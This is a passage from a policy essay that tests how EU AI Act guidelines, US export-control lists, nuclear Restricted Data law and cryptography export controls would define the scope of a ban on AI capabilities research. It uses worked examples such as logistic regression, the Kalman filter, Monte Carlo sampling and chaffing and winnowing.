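The European Commission had to explain where inference begins, so it approved draft guidelines in February 2025 and formally issued them in July. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They describe four groups of software that fall outside the definition, even though some of that software can infer "in a narrow manner".

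**Mathematical optimization.** This exclusion covers systems that improve mathematical optimization, or that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission's reason is that these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". It treats many years of established use as one sign of this. Its examples include machine-learning models that approximate clouds or turbulence in a weather simulation, and models that predict network traffic so that a satellite can allocate its bandwidth.

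The passage conflates logistic regression, a statistical model, with the optimization methods used to fit it, such as the quasi-Newton method in item 1. Read strictly, the sentence exempts software that accelerates regression but leaves unclear whether regression itself is exempt. The Commission probably meant to exempt both.

The Commission's reason also conflicts with the rest of the guidelines. A few paragraphs later, they define basic data processing as work without any "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, but logistic regression learns its weights from data. Earlier, they give a spam filter trained on labelled emails as an example of an AI system, and logistic regression is a common way to build one. A statistician could therefore cite the guidelines to argue either that logistic regression is an AI system or that it isn't.

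A method's age also does not help much to distinguish harmless methods from those that train frontier models. Control engineers had the equations of backpropagation, which is used to train these models, by about 1960. A new method can also be harmless, such as a better way to fit a regression.

The Commission excludes basic data processing from the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Its examples are databases that filter records, ordinary spreadsheets, and software that calculates a population average from a survey, which deals with Glauner's objection. The definition also excludes systems intended solely for descriptive analysis, hypothesis testing or charts, because they present data without recommending anything.

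However, hypothesis testing and prediction are hard to separate. To test whether a drug affects readmission, a statistician may fit a logistic regression and check whether the drug's weight differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The hospital can then use the same fitted weights to predict which patients will return. This part of the definition is therefore function-based, because the exclusion depends on the model's intended use.

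**Classical heuristics** are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when finding the exact one would take too long. The guidelines give the example of a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves, assumes that each player will choose the best one, and scores the resulting positions by a formula. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked mainly this way. The Commission excludes such programs because they apply predefined rules and do not learn from data. But looking ahead through moves is a search method, and the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI. Half of the deleted line from 2021 therefore reappears in the guidance, under logic-based approaches.

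A system is also outside the definition of an AI system if a "basic statistical learning rule" could match its performance. One example is a system that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. This exclusion depends on how well the system performs, whatever technique it uses. Taken literally, it covers a huge neural network that predicts share prices no better than their historical average does. The developer would find this out only after training the network, which would be too late under a research ban.

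The European Commission concedes that it can't exhaustively list the systems inside or outside the Act's definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1). That is tolerable in a product law, especially since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. It would be much harder to accept in a criminal law, because scientists need to know whether their work is covered before they start. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, which would amend the Act, left the definition unchanged.

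The optimization exclusion would cause a different problem if a ban copied it. The weather and satellite examples qualify because machine learning saves computation or time without losing performance. A ban on capabilities research is partly meant to stop such savings in AI training. The improved polynomials in *The Polar Express*, for example, accelerate a well-established matrix method. A company could argue that the exclusion covers them, even when it uses them to train a language model.

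### The American list of 2018

Export controls require a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technical information abroad. They can also apply inside US laboratories, because US law treats releasing controlled source code or technology to a foreign national as an export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the Commerce Department to identify and control "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) says legislators deliberately kept the law broad so that officials could interpret it widely.

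The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a notice that November, asking for advice on how to identify these technologies. It named 14 categories. One was AI and machine learning, which it divided into 11 topics. C4ISRNET's *To maintain tech edge, US seeks export controls on AI* (2018), a report on a defence-technology news site, reproduces them:

- neural networks and deep learning
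- evolutionary and genetic computation
- reinforcement learning
- computer vision
- expert systems
- speech and audio processing
- natural language processing
- planning, such as scheduling and game playing
- audio and video manipulation
- AI cloud technologies
- AI chipsets

The notice restricted nothing by itself, and it excluded "fundamental research", which broadly means research whose results the researchers are free to publish. The notice still alarmed universities and companies. The department received more than 200 responses, according to *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for 'Emerging Technologies'* (Schwarber, 2019). IBM, which favoured controls on a narrow list, complained that many of the categories included technologies that people around the world had used for years.

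The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank, noted that companies had used expert systems since at least the 1980s and that natural language processing dates from the 1950s. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), an advocacy group, wrote that almost all modern software uses machine learning, from phones to thermostats, and compared controls on openly available AI to export controls on electricity. Both organisations wanted AI left off the list entirely, so they had reason to stress its breadth. But the history is right, so "emerging" is an odd label for these fields.

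In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that AI software has no precise legal definition and that nobody could practically list all the algorithms, architectures, weights and datasets behind it. He expected careful researchers to share less than the law allowed, while "the brazen" would exploit the ambiguity. His objection applies directly to a research ban. If he was right, a vague list would restrict too much and still be evaded, and the burden would fall mostly on honest researchers. Matheny preferred controls on the machines that make AI chips, because only a few firms build them and they are hard to copy or steal.

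In their *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), the Council on Governmental Relations and four other associations representing universities urged officials to define controls by specific technical parameters. They warned against the phrase "capable for use with", since a general tool may be usable with almost anything. They proposed that a technology should count as emerging only if it is required for a specific, identifiable weapon, intelligence or terrorist application, gives the United States a specific military or intelligence advantage, and is unavailable abroad.

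Such a rule would not cover logistic regression or the Kalman filter. But it also would not cover most AI capabilities research, because the people doing it usually want a model that is better in general, not one for a particular weapon.

Others thought the existing controls were too weak. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that precise thresholds were a relic of the Cold War. It wanted officials to ask whether the United States should transfer a technology to China, and whether preventing the transfer would do more harm than good to American technology. Officials can apply these questions to a technique nobody had foreseen, but a researcher cannot work out the answers in advance.

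### The geospatial software rule of 2020

The first American control explicitly on AI software was far narrower than the notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) took effect in January 2020 and required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It covered software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used for images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of measured points that describe a surface). The software also had to have all four of these features:

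1. It lets the user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface.
2. It adjusts the marked examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network to detect the object.
4. It finds objects in the imagery by matching their rotational patterns.

The law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) that the bureau issued the rule under a 2012 power to impose temporary controls quickly, not as a result of the 2018 notice. The rule covered the software but not the know-how needed to write it.

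None of the eight test items would fall under this wording. It follows Schuett's advice to combine a technique with a use, and it shows that officials can write a control on neural networks that doesn't affect statisticians, radar engineers or meteorologists. But the control is also easy to avoid. Dave Aitel, the founder of a security company, writes in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* that the same code would not be controlled if it were meant for analysing medical images or 3-D games. He adds that the first three features are routine in machine learning. The law firm WSGR advised that software lacking any one of the four features was probably not covered, but that separate programs that together had all four probably were.

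However, the regulations do not define "geospatial", and Akin Gump wondered whether the term might include laser scans from cars, security cameras on buildings, or a panoramic phone video with location data.

The rule also became outdated quickly. In October 2020, nine months after it took effect, Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google released the vision transformer, which recognises images without a convolutional network. A program that used a vision transformer to do everything on the bureau's list would not meet the rule's description.

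The Bureau of Industry and Security had to seek agreement from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls. According to the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which extended the control for a third year, the group did not formally meet in 2020 and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. Any further extension had to appear in the government's official journal. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulation checked in June 2026, still gives 6 January 2023 as the end date and shows no later amendment, so the control appears to have lapsed.

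### Four test items under the three broader definitions

The table shows how a research ban would treat four items if it borrowed the wording of the 2021 annex, the current EU definition or the American list, without the exemptions for research. The ban should spare three of the items and cover the other.

| Test item | EU list of 2021 | Current EU definition, with guidelines | US list of AI topics, 2018 |
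|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logistic regression | Covered | Probably spared | Probably spared |
| 2. Kalman filter | Covered | Probably spared | Spared |
| 3. Data assimilation | Covered | Spared | Spared |
| 6. More efficient language-model architecture | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The 2021 list covers logistic regression twice, as a statistical approach and as supervised machine learning. The Kalman filter is a form of Bayesian estimation, which combines an earlier estimate with new data according to how reliable each is. Take the earlier example of an aircraft with an estimated height of 1,000 metres and a radar reading of 1,010. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, with variance $P$ for the estimate and $R$ for the reading, the best combined estimate is

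$$\hat h=1000+\frac{P}{P+R}\,(1010-1000)$$

The fraction is the Kalman gain, so the earlier gain of 0.5 corresponds to equal variances. Data assimilation reaches the same answer by optimization. Applied to this one height, it looks for the value of $s$ that minimises

$$J(s)=\frac{(s-1000)^2}{2P}+\frac{(1010-s)^2}{2R}$$

With equal variances, the minimum is at 1,005 metres, as before. A meteorologist solves the same kind of problem for millions of numbers at once, and the 2021 list covers this work as both Bayesian estimation and optimization.

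The Kalman filter probably falls outside the current EU definition because engineers derive its rules from physics, though many engineers estimate the noise levels from recorded data, and one could call that learning. Data assimilation is more likely to fall outside the definition. The European Commission exempts even machine learning when it estimates parameters for an established physics model, so the conventional method should be exempt too. Item 6 is clearly covered, since the guidelines mention language models that predict the next token as an example of machine learning.

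The American list does well here mainly because it has no entry for statistics or optimization. The statistician might still worry, because the entry on neural networks includes "classification" as an example, and R's nnet package fits a logistic regression with neural-network code. The radar engineer would also have had to look beyond the AI topics, because another of the 14 categories was position, navigation and timing technology.

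The current EU definition and the American list handle these four test items quite well. But none of the items is a harmless neural network, and there are far more of those than there are frontier models. An ecologist who uses nnet to predict where a bird species lives would be working on a topic on the American list and probably building an AI system under the EU definition. A ban based on either one would make the ecologist apply for permission or break the law.

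### Updates and exemptions

A list of techniques covers too much if its terms are general and soon goes out of date if they are specific. "Neural networks" will remain a useful category for a long time, but a law that used the term would immediately cover ecologists who use them. "Deep convolutional neural network" is much narrower, and a competing technique appeared within a year. Similarly, a law that named transformers in 2021 would have missed Mamba two years later. Names also vary between fields, so a company could accurately call its backpropagation code an adjoint solver.

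Defenders of lists can reply that officials can revise them. The 2021 proposal would have let the European Commission amend the annex without a new law, and the American universities expected regular updates to any list of emerging technologies. The current guidelines are also meant to change as new cases arise, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*. Revisions can also take effect quickly, as the geospatial rule did on the day the bureau published it.

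International agreement is slower. *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), put the delay between identifying a technology and harmonising controls on it at up to four years. It therefore recommended formal definitions only for the narrowest band of technology. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 81 in four years. A treaty body could act sooner, but it would first have to learn of a new technique, and AI companies keep many of theirs secret. Publishing an update would also reveal to everyone which techniques the experts consider powerful.

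Exemptions are the other standard remedy, and export law already relies heavily on them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* explains that controls generally exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. It adds that basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that they would usually not be controlled, even when the finished model was.

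This exemption protects the statistician and the mathematician, but it also protects the team in item 6 if they publish their architecture. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to publish such work, so a ban like theirs could not copy an exemption that depends on the freedom to publish. It could exempt whole fields instead, such as weather forecasting and medical statistics. But a forecaster might then invent a more efficient neural-network architecture and publish it legally, and an AI company could try it on text.

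## Nuclear Restricted Data and the mathematics it left open

US nuclear law restricts information about one application, nuclear weapons and the material that fuels them, whatever field the information comes from. It has no list of forbidden techniques. That makes it the closest working model for a research ban, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for theirs. A history of classification on the Federation of American Scientists website describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a program for restricting the spread of information.

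### Secret until released

The 1946 Act created a legal category called Restricted Data. Under the 1954 version, which is still in force, the term means "all data concerning" three subjects, as the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* sets out:

1. designing, building or using atomic weapons
2. making plutonium and some kinds of enriched uranium, which the Act calls special nuclear material
3. generating energy from that material

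The only exception is data the government has released. Section 142 of the Act requires officials, now at the Department of Energy, to release data when publishing it would not put national defence at undue risk.

Everything within the three subjects is therefore secret from the moment it exists, and lawyers call such information "born secret". Under ordinary classification, an official has to decide that something is secret, and can do so only for information that the government owns, produces or controls. Restricted Data has no such limit. *10 C.F.R. Part 1045* (1997), an earlier version of the department's rules, applied even to a person "who might generate" the information. In 2001 the department used this power to classify parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed.

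The Atomic Energy Act mainly restricts communication. A court can order someone not to publish Restricted Data, and the heaviest penalties are for people who pass it on intending to harm the United States or help another country, or with reason to believe that this will happen. A physicist who works out a bomb design alone and tells nobody has not committed that offence. An AI research ban would go further if it also prohibited experiments.

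Taken literally, "all data concerning" weapon design would include a great deal of ordinary science. The department deals with this through presumptions, which are listed in the eCFR under *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?* Officials presume that mathematics, theoretical and experimental physics, and engineering are unclassified, and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data. They also presume that the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are classified if those properties are "principally useful only" for designing and analysing weapons. Officials can depart from a presumption if they have a reason.

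### The Monte Carlo method

Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, also produced mathematics that statisticians now use every day. In 1946 Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician who had worked there, was playing solitaire while he recovered from an illness. He wondered how often a game would come out. The exact calculation was hopeless, but he could play many random games and count the successes. If 10 out of 100 games come out, the estimate is 10%, with a typical error of

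$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{100}}=0.03$$

or 3 percentage points. With 10,000 games the error falls to 0.3 points.

Ulam and John von Neumann realised that a computer could follow neutrons through a bomb in the same way. A neutron flies in a straight line until it hits an atomic nucleus. To choose how far it goes, the program draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$d=-\frac{\ln u}{n\sigma}$$

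Here $n$ is the number of nuclei in each cubic centimetre, and $\sigma$, the cross-section, is the effective target area of each nucleus. The average distance is $1/(n\sigma)$. If that is 3 centimetres and $u$ is 0.5, the neutron travels about 2.1 centimetres. Further random numbers determine whether the nucleus deflects the neutron, absorbs it, or splits and releases more. After following many neutrons, the program can estimate whether each generation is larger than the one before, in which case the chain reaction grows.

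Los Alamos scientists ran these simulations in 1948 on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. A year later Nicholas Metropolis and Ulam described the general approach in *The Monte Carlo Method*, a paper in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. They illustrated it with examples from solitaire and cosmic rays.

The government treated the parts of the distance formula differently. The method was public from 1949. Many values of $\sigma$ for uranium-235 and plutonium stayed secret until 1955, when several countries compared their measurements at a conference in Geneva. In a weapon, $n$ depends on how tightly the explosives squeeze the core, and the department still presumes that such information, like the weapon's dimensions, is Restricted Data. One line of a computer program can therefore contain a published method, a declassified measurement and a secret.

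Metropolis, Arianna and Marshall Rosenbluth, and Augusta and Edward Teller published a second method in 1953, in the *Journal of Chemical Physics*. They ran it on MANIAC, a Los Alamos computer that also did calculations for the hydrogen bomb, but their paper was about a simple model of a fluid. They wanted to sample arrangements of particles in proportion to $e^{-E/kT}$, where $E$ is the energy of the arrangement, $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant. Their program proposes a small random move that changes the energy by $\Delta E$, and accepts it with probability

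$$\min\!\big(1,\;e^{-\Delta E/kT}\big)$$

The Metropolis algorithm always accepts a move that lowers the energy, and accepts one that raises it by $kT$ about 37% of the time. It needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so nobody has to add up the contributions of every possible arrangement.

Bayesian statisticians face a similar sum, and the Metropolis algorithm lets them avoid computing it. A hospital statistician can use the algorithm to find the range of weights in a logistic regression that fit the data reasonably well. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski used a closely related sampling rule to train the Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network. In reinforcement learning, developers often use Monte Carlo estimates too, judging a model's average reward from a sample of its attempts.

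If officials had kept these methods secret because of where they came from, statistics would have suffered, though probably not for long. Enrico Fermi had already used random sampling by hand in the 1930s, and someone else would have rediscovered it.

The government can also restrict software without classifying it. Medical physicists estimate radiation doses with MCNP, a Monte Carlo program descended from the bomb calculations and still developed at Los Alamos. The program is unclassified, but export rules apply to it and users have to request a copy.

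### Laser fusion

The boundary was harder to draw where a peaceful technology used the same physics as a weapon. In inertial confinement fusion, lasers or other beams compress a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. The process might one day generate electricity, but a hydrogen bomb also works by compressing fusion fuel.

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then administered the Act, let John Nuckolls and colleagues publish the basic idea of laser compression in *Nature*. It kept secret a variant called indirect drive, in which lasers heat the inside of a small metal container and the resulting X-rays compress the capsule. A hydrogen bomb uses radiation from a fission explosion in much the same way. The Department of Energy declassified most of the laboratory work on indirect drive in December 1993. In December 2022 scientists at the National Ignition Facility in California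 used it to get 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and the department announced the result at a press conference.

For about two decades, the law restricted research that could have been useful for energy, including work by private researchers. When the physicist Keith Brueckner developed laser-fusion designs for KMS Industries, the commission claimed them as Restricted Data and let the work continue only under an agreement with the government. In 1976 a Soviet physicist, Leonid Rudakov, told American audiences about a related approach, and US officials treated what he had said as classified.

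The current rules presume that the other main approach to fusion, which holds the fuel in place with magnetic fields, is unclassified. They don't list inertial confinement as either presumed classified or presumed unclassified.

### A secret assembled from public sources

A journalist tested the limits of the definition in 1979. Howard Morland worked out the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his article. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data even if its ingredients were public, because Morland had put them together correctly. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge blocked publication. Six months later a newspaper printed another amateur's letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether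 information that a private citizen deduces can be born secret.

This matters for AI because many advances combine published ideas. DeepSeek's engineers stabilised a new architecture with a procedure that statisticians had used on census tables in 1940. Under the government's theory, each idea could be legal to publish while the combination was not, and an engineer would have no way to look up which combinations to avoid.

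A language model might also assemble a secret from public sources. The ATOMIC Act, a bill described in KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), would count an AI system's generation of Restricted Data as a nuclear incident.

### Andreessen's account

The investor Marc Andreessen brought nuclear secrecy into the politics of AI in 2024, while explaining why he supported Donald Trump. He said Biden administration officials had told him and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, that the government had once made whole areas of physics secret and could do the same to the mathematics of AI. In the version Fortune (2024) reported that July, the officials said they would classify "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Andreessen said he could not tolerate the idea of linear algebra becoming a state secret.

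He repeated the story that December and again in January 2025. In the January version, quoted by Mind Matters, the official's threat had become conditional ("If we need to do that"). Horowitz's version is milder still. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026), he recalls arguing that regulating AI models means outlawing parts of mathematics or limiting how much of it people can do. He says the official replied, "Yes, we can do that." The accounts range from a plan to a claim about what the government has the power to do, and all come from the two investors.

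Andreessen had also said that officials wanted only a few large companies to build AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not think that was true and had heard nothing like it in his own meetings with the administration, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, did not directly say yes or no when an interviewer asked him about it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Altman's reply did not address the remark about classifying mathematics.

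The remark exaggerates the history. Indirect-drive fusion did disappear from the open literature for years, but linear algebra never did, and the present rules presume that even theoretical physics is open. Horowitz adds that secrecy failed anyway, because Soviet spies obtained the design of the bomb. They did, but the government had a more modest aim than permanent secrecy. The Department of Energy booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, available on the FAS website, gives the purpose as slowing the spread of nuclear weapons.

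The neutron simulations also count against Horowitz's claim that restricting AI means restricting mathematics. They were mathematics too, and the government published the method while keeping the numbers secret. But his worry has some basis. The National Security Agency is considering security clearances for some AI research on cryptography, according to a Reuters report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*.

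### The same wording applied to AI

Suppose a law restricted "all data concerning the design or training of frontier models", except what an agency had released, and presumed that mathematics, statistics and general engineering were open. Logistic regression, the Kalman filter, data assimilation and the convergence proof (items 1, 2, 3 and 5) would be legal to publish. The faster matrix routine (item 4) would probably be legal too if officials followed the Monte Carlo precedent, unless the programmer had written it for one particular frontier model.

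The law would also cover the three items that a ban should catch: the more efficient architecture, the method for training across distant clusters, and the general reinforcement-learning recipe. Because it would not name a technique, it would not go out of date when someone replaced the transformer. On these eight items it does better than any of the lists in Europe or the United States.

That result depends heavily on the officials who decide what to release. They could borrow the nuclear test, restricting results "principally useful only" for frontier models and releasing the rest. They would release the polynomials in *The Polar Express*, since scientists in other fields also compute polar factors. The transformer would have been harder to judge. Its inventors designed it for translation in 2017, and others later used it to recognise images and predict the shapes of proteins. An official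 in 2017 would have had to guess which use would matter most. Officials would also have more to review than their early nuclear counterparts, because companies and universities around the world publish thousands of machine learning papers every month, while most early nuclear secrets came from a few government laboratories.

### Plutonium and chips

Nuclear officials could leave mathematics open because a bomb needs rare material. Someone who knows every detail of a design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large industrial plant, so publishing the Monte Carlo method did not give anyone a weapon.

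Turning a general method into a finished product takes much less work in AI than in nuclear weapons. A developer can add the optimizer Muon to a training run by choosing it from a software library, and a better set of polynomials for Muon is a small table of numbers. A trained model is also easier to spread than a warhead, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it, while every warhead needs its own plutonium.

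Advocates of a ban can answer that training a frontier model also requires scarce material, namely specialised chips. If governments controlled those chips, a leaked architecture would be of little use without them, just as a leaked bomb design is of little use without plutonium. Officials could then release borderline mathematics without much danger. Chips are harder to control than plutonium because they have many legitimate uses, but the comparison is fair at the start of a ban.

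A limit on a physical input becomes weaker as methods improve. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency now uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a rough measure of what someone would need to make a bomb. Better designs reduce the requirement, but the physics of chain reactions prevents it from falling indefinitely. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for the computation needed to train a capable AI model, so a limit on chips would need support from a research ban in a way that limits on uranium never did. That ban would have to stop many modest gains in efficiency, including some that look like ordinary numerical analysis.

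## Export controls on cryptography and intrusion software

Encryption software runs on any computer and, unlike a bomb, needs no rare material, so US officials who wanted to slow its spread had to control the software itself, and sometimes the ideas behind it. They defined the controlled products by what they did, covering those that keep information secret and largely sparing those that only prove who sent a message. In 2013 a group of governments tried a similar approach with software that breaks into computers. Both controls restricted work that officials had not meant to cover, and they eventually rewrote both.

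### Academic papers and the NSA

Governments did most serious research on ciphers until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and university research grew quickly. In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers as a private citizen, warning that papers at its conferences might violate the rules on exporting arms. That October Hellman presented two students' work himself, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, who thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student.

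The government could also impose secrecy orders on inventions described in patent applications. In 1978 it imposed one on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent. It withdrew the order about two months later, after he and his university protested.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a compromise, so the American Council on Education convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse, and ciphers, unlike bomb designs, were not automatically classified.

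Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that the NSA had not shown that publication did any harm, and that restraints on cryptography would damage research in mathematics and computer science more generally. He thought the agency should protect its advantage by doing better research than everyone else.

The voluntary system depended on everybody's cooperation. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, after the NSA objected. John Gilmore, a programmer, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet. The paper described two ciphers and Snefru, a program that was not a cipher and that the government was willing to let people export.

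### Snuffle

Snefru is a one-way hash function, which turns its input into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. Anyone can compute the fingerprint, but finding an input that produces a given fingerprint should be practically impossible. A changed file has a different fingerprint, so people use hash functions to check whether someone has tampered with a program.

The arms rules covered cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality". A hash function cannot keep a message secret by itself, because nobody can recover the message from the function's output. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, thought this distinction between ciphers and hash functions was silly. In June 1990 he released a short program that turns any good hash function into a cipher (Bernstein 1990, *snuffle, a very simple Snefru-based encryption package*).

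Snuffle starts by making a mask, a list of 32 numbers between 0 and 255:

$$m=H(k\oplus s)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $k$ is a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The symbol $s$ stands for the last 64 values from an internal record, which the receiver can reconstruct from the encrypted text that has already arrived. The operation $\oplus$ combines $k$ and $s$ bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Snuffle then uses the mask to disguise the next 32 characters. Leaving out some extra mixing with earlier characters, the encrypted character $c_i$ is

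$$c_i=(p_i+m_i)\bmod 256$$

where $p_i$ is the original character, written as a number. The letter A has the code 65. If the mask value is 200, the sum is 265, and subtracting 256 leaves 9. The receiver computes the same mask, subtracts 200 from 9 and adds 256 to get 65 again.

The sender and receiver both run the hash function forwards, so it doesn't matter that nobody can reverse it. An eavesdropper can work out $s$ but not the mask, because computing the mask also requires $k$. The notes that came with the program described encryption and hashing as "fundamentally equivalent".

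In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department, which administered the arms rules, for permission to publish Snuffle internationally. In his letter, *Commodity Jurisdiction Request for snuffle 5.0 software* (1992), he pointed out that the encryption and decryption parts were only 15 lines of code each and contained "no cryptographic technology per se". All of the cryptography was in the hash function, and Xerox was already distributing one for free.

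That August the department ruled that the software was a munition. Bernstein could not tell whether the ruling also covered his academic paper, so he asked again, listing five items separately: the paper, the two programs and two sets of instructions in English. In October 1993 the department replied that all five were munitions. After he sued, it said that the ruling applied only to the programs. By July 1996 it had decided that the paper was not controlled at all. The instructions could be published or taught freely, but sending them abroad required a licence if the aim was to help a foreigner operate cryptographic software.

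It took four years to settle the status of one paper, and the status of the instructions still depended on why someone sent them. *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the correspondence.

### Secrecy from authentication

Snuffle needed a secret key and an extra program, which officials could recognise as a cipher. In *Chaffing and Winnowing* (1998), Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, showed how to make a message secret without a recognisable cipher program. His method used software that only authenticates messages, a type of software the government automatically approved for export.

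Authentication software computes a tag, called a message authentication code, from the contents of each packet of data and a secret key, and attaches it to the packet. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the packet if the result doesn't match. The packet is not encrypted, so anyone can read it.

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the bits 1, 0, 1, and their secret key is 37. She puts each bit in its own packet with a serial number. To make the tag, she multiplies the serial number by 10, adds the bit, multiplies the result by 37, and takes the remainder after dividing by 101. For the first packet, $37\times11=407$, which leaves a remainder of 3. Her packets, written as serial number, bit and tag, are

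$$(1,1,3)\qquad(2,0,33)\qquad(3,1,36)$$

Someone now adds fake packets, or "chaff", with the opposite bits and random tags:

$$(1,0,58)\qquad(2,1,91)\qquad(3,0,12)$$

An eavesdropper sees both a 0 and a 1 for every serial number and can't tell which is real, but Bob can by checking the tags. The correct tag for serial number 1 and bit 0 would be 67, so he discards the packet with tag 58. He rejects the other two fakes in the same way, leaving 1, 0, 1. This formula would be easy to crack, but real systems use tags that look random to anyone without the key. A random 64-bit tag has about a one in $10^{19}$ chance of being valid.

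Adding chaff doesn't require the key. In Rivest's scenario, Alice and Bob only want authentication, and Alice's internet provider, Charles, adds the chaff on his own initiative. Their messages become secret even though nobody has run an encryption program. Charles doesn't have to invent the fake packets. He could mix in somebody else's authenticated messages, and each receiver would discard the ones meant for the other.

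The one-bit version is very wasteful, since each packet may be about 100 bits long. In Rivest's efficient version, Alice first scrambles a long message so that nobody can read any of it without every piece. The scrambling uses no key, so anyone with all the pieces can undo it. She then sends the pieces in authenticated blocks of 1,024 bits, and relatively few fake blocks are enough to hide the message.

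The New York Times covered the method that week as a possible way around the export rules (Markoff 1998, *New Method To Veil Data Could Upstage Export Policy*). Rivest conceded that the whole process counts as encryption if the term includes every technique for achieving confidentiality. The old arms rules may have been worded that broadly, but to enforce that wording, officials would have had to restrict either authentication software, which was widely used to protect data from tampering, or the sending of meaningless packets. Few people used the method, but it shows that permitted components can perform a forbidden function when different people combine them, possibly without any of them intending it.

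### The Bernstein rulings and the end of most controls

Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. That December she held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication. She also found the exemptions for academic work vague, though not the rules as a whole. One exemption covered general mathematical principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges and universities", so it gave little protection to a mathematician with a new theorem.

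President Clinton had just moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules as well. He won again in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997). The new rules left printed source code uncontrolled but required a licence to export the same code on a disk or put it on the internet. The developers of the encryption program PGP used this difference to export its code legally as books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages to rebuild the program.

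In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer, but the majority rejected the idea that "one drop" of functionality removes constitutional protection. It also objected that officials had no clear criteria for refusing a licence, that they could delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the President, and that applicants could not appeal to a court.

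The ruling was narrow. The judges stressed that much software is not expressive, and they did not decide whether a licensing system with clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt judicial review would be lawful. But they also said that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as opposed to encryption products, seemed to "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". That remark counts against a ban on publishing AI research in the United States. The dissenting judge thought that encryption code was mainly functional, and a court could find his view more persuasive for code that trains a frontier model.

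The decision never became a lasting precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a history of the case, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the appeal before a larger panel. The government then changed the rules again, and the court sent the case back. In 2003 Patel dismissed it because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

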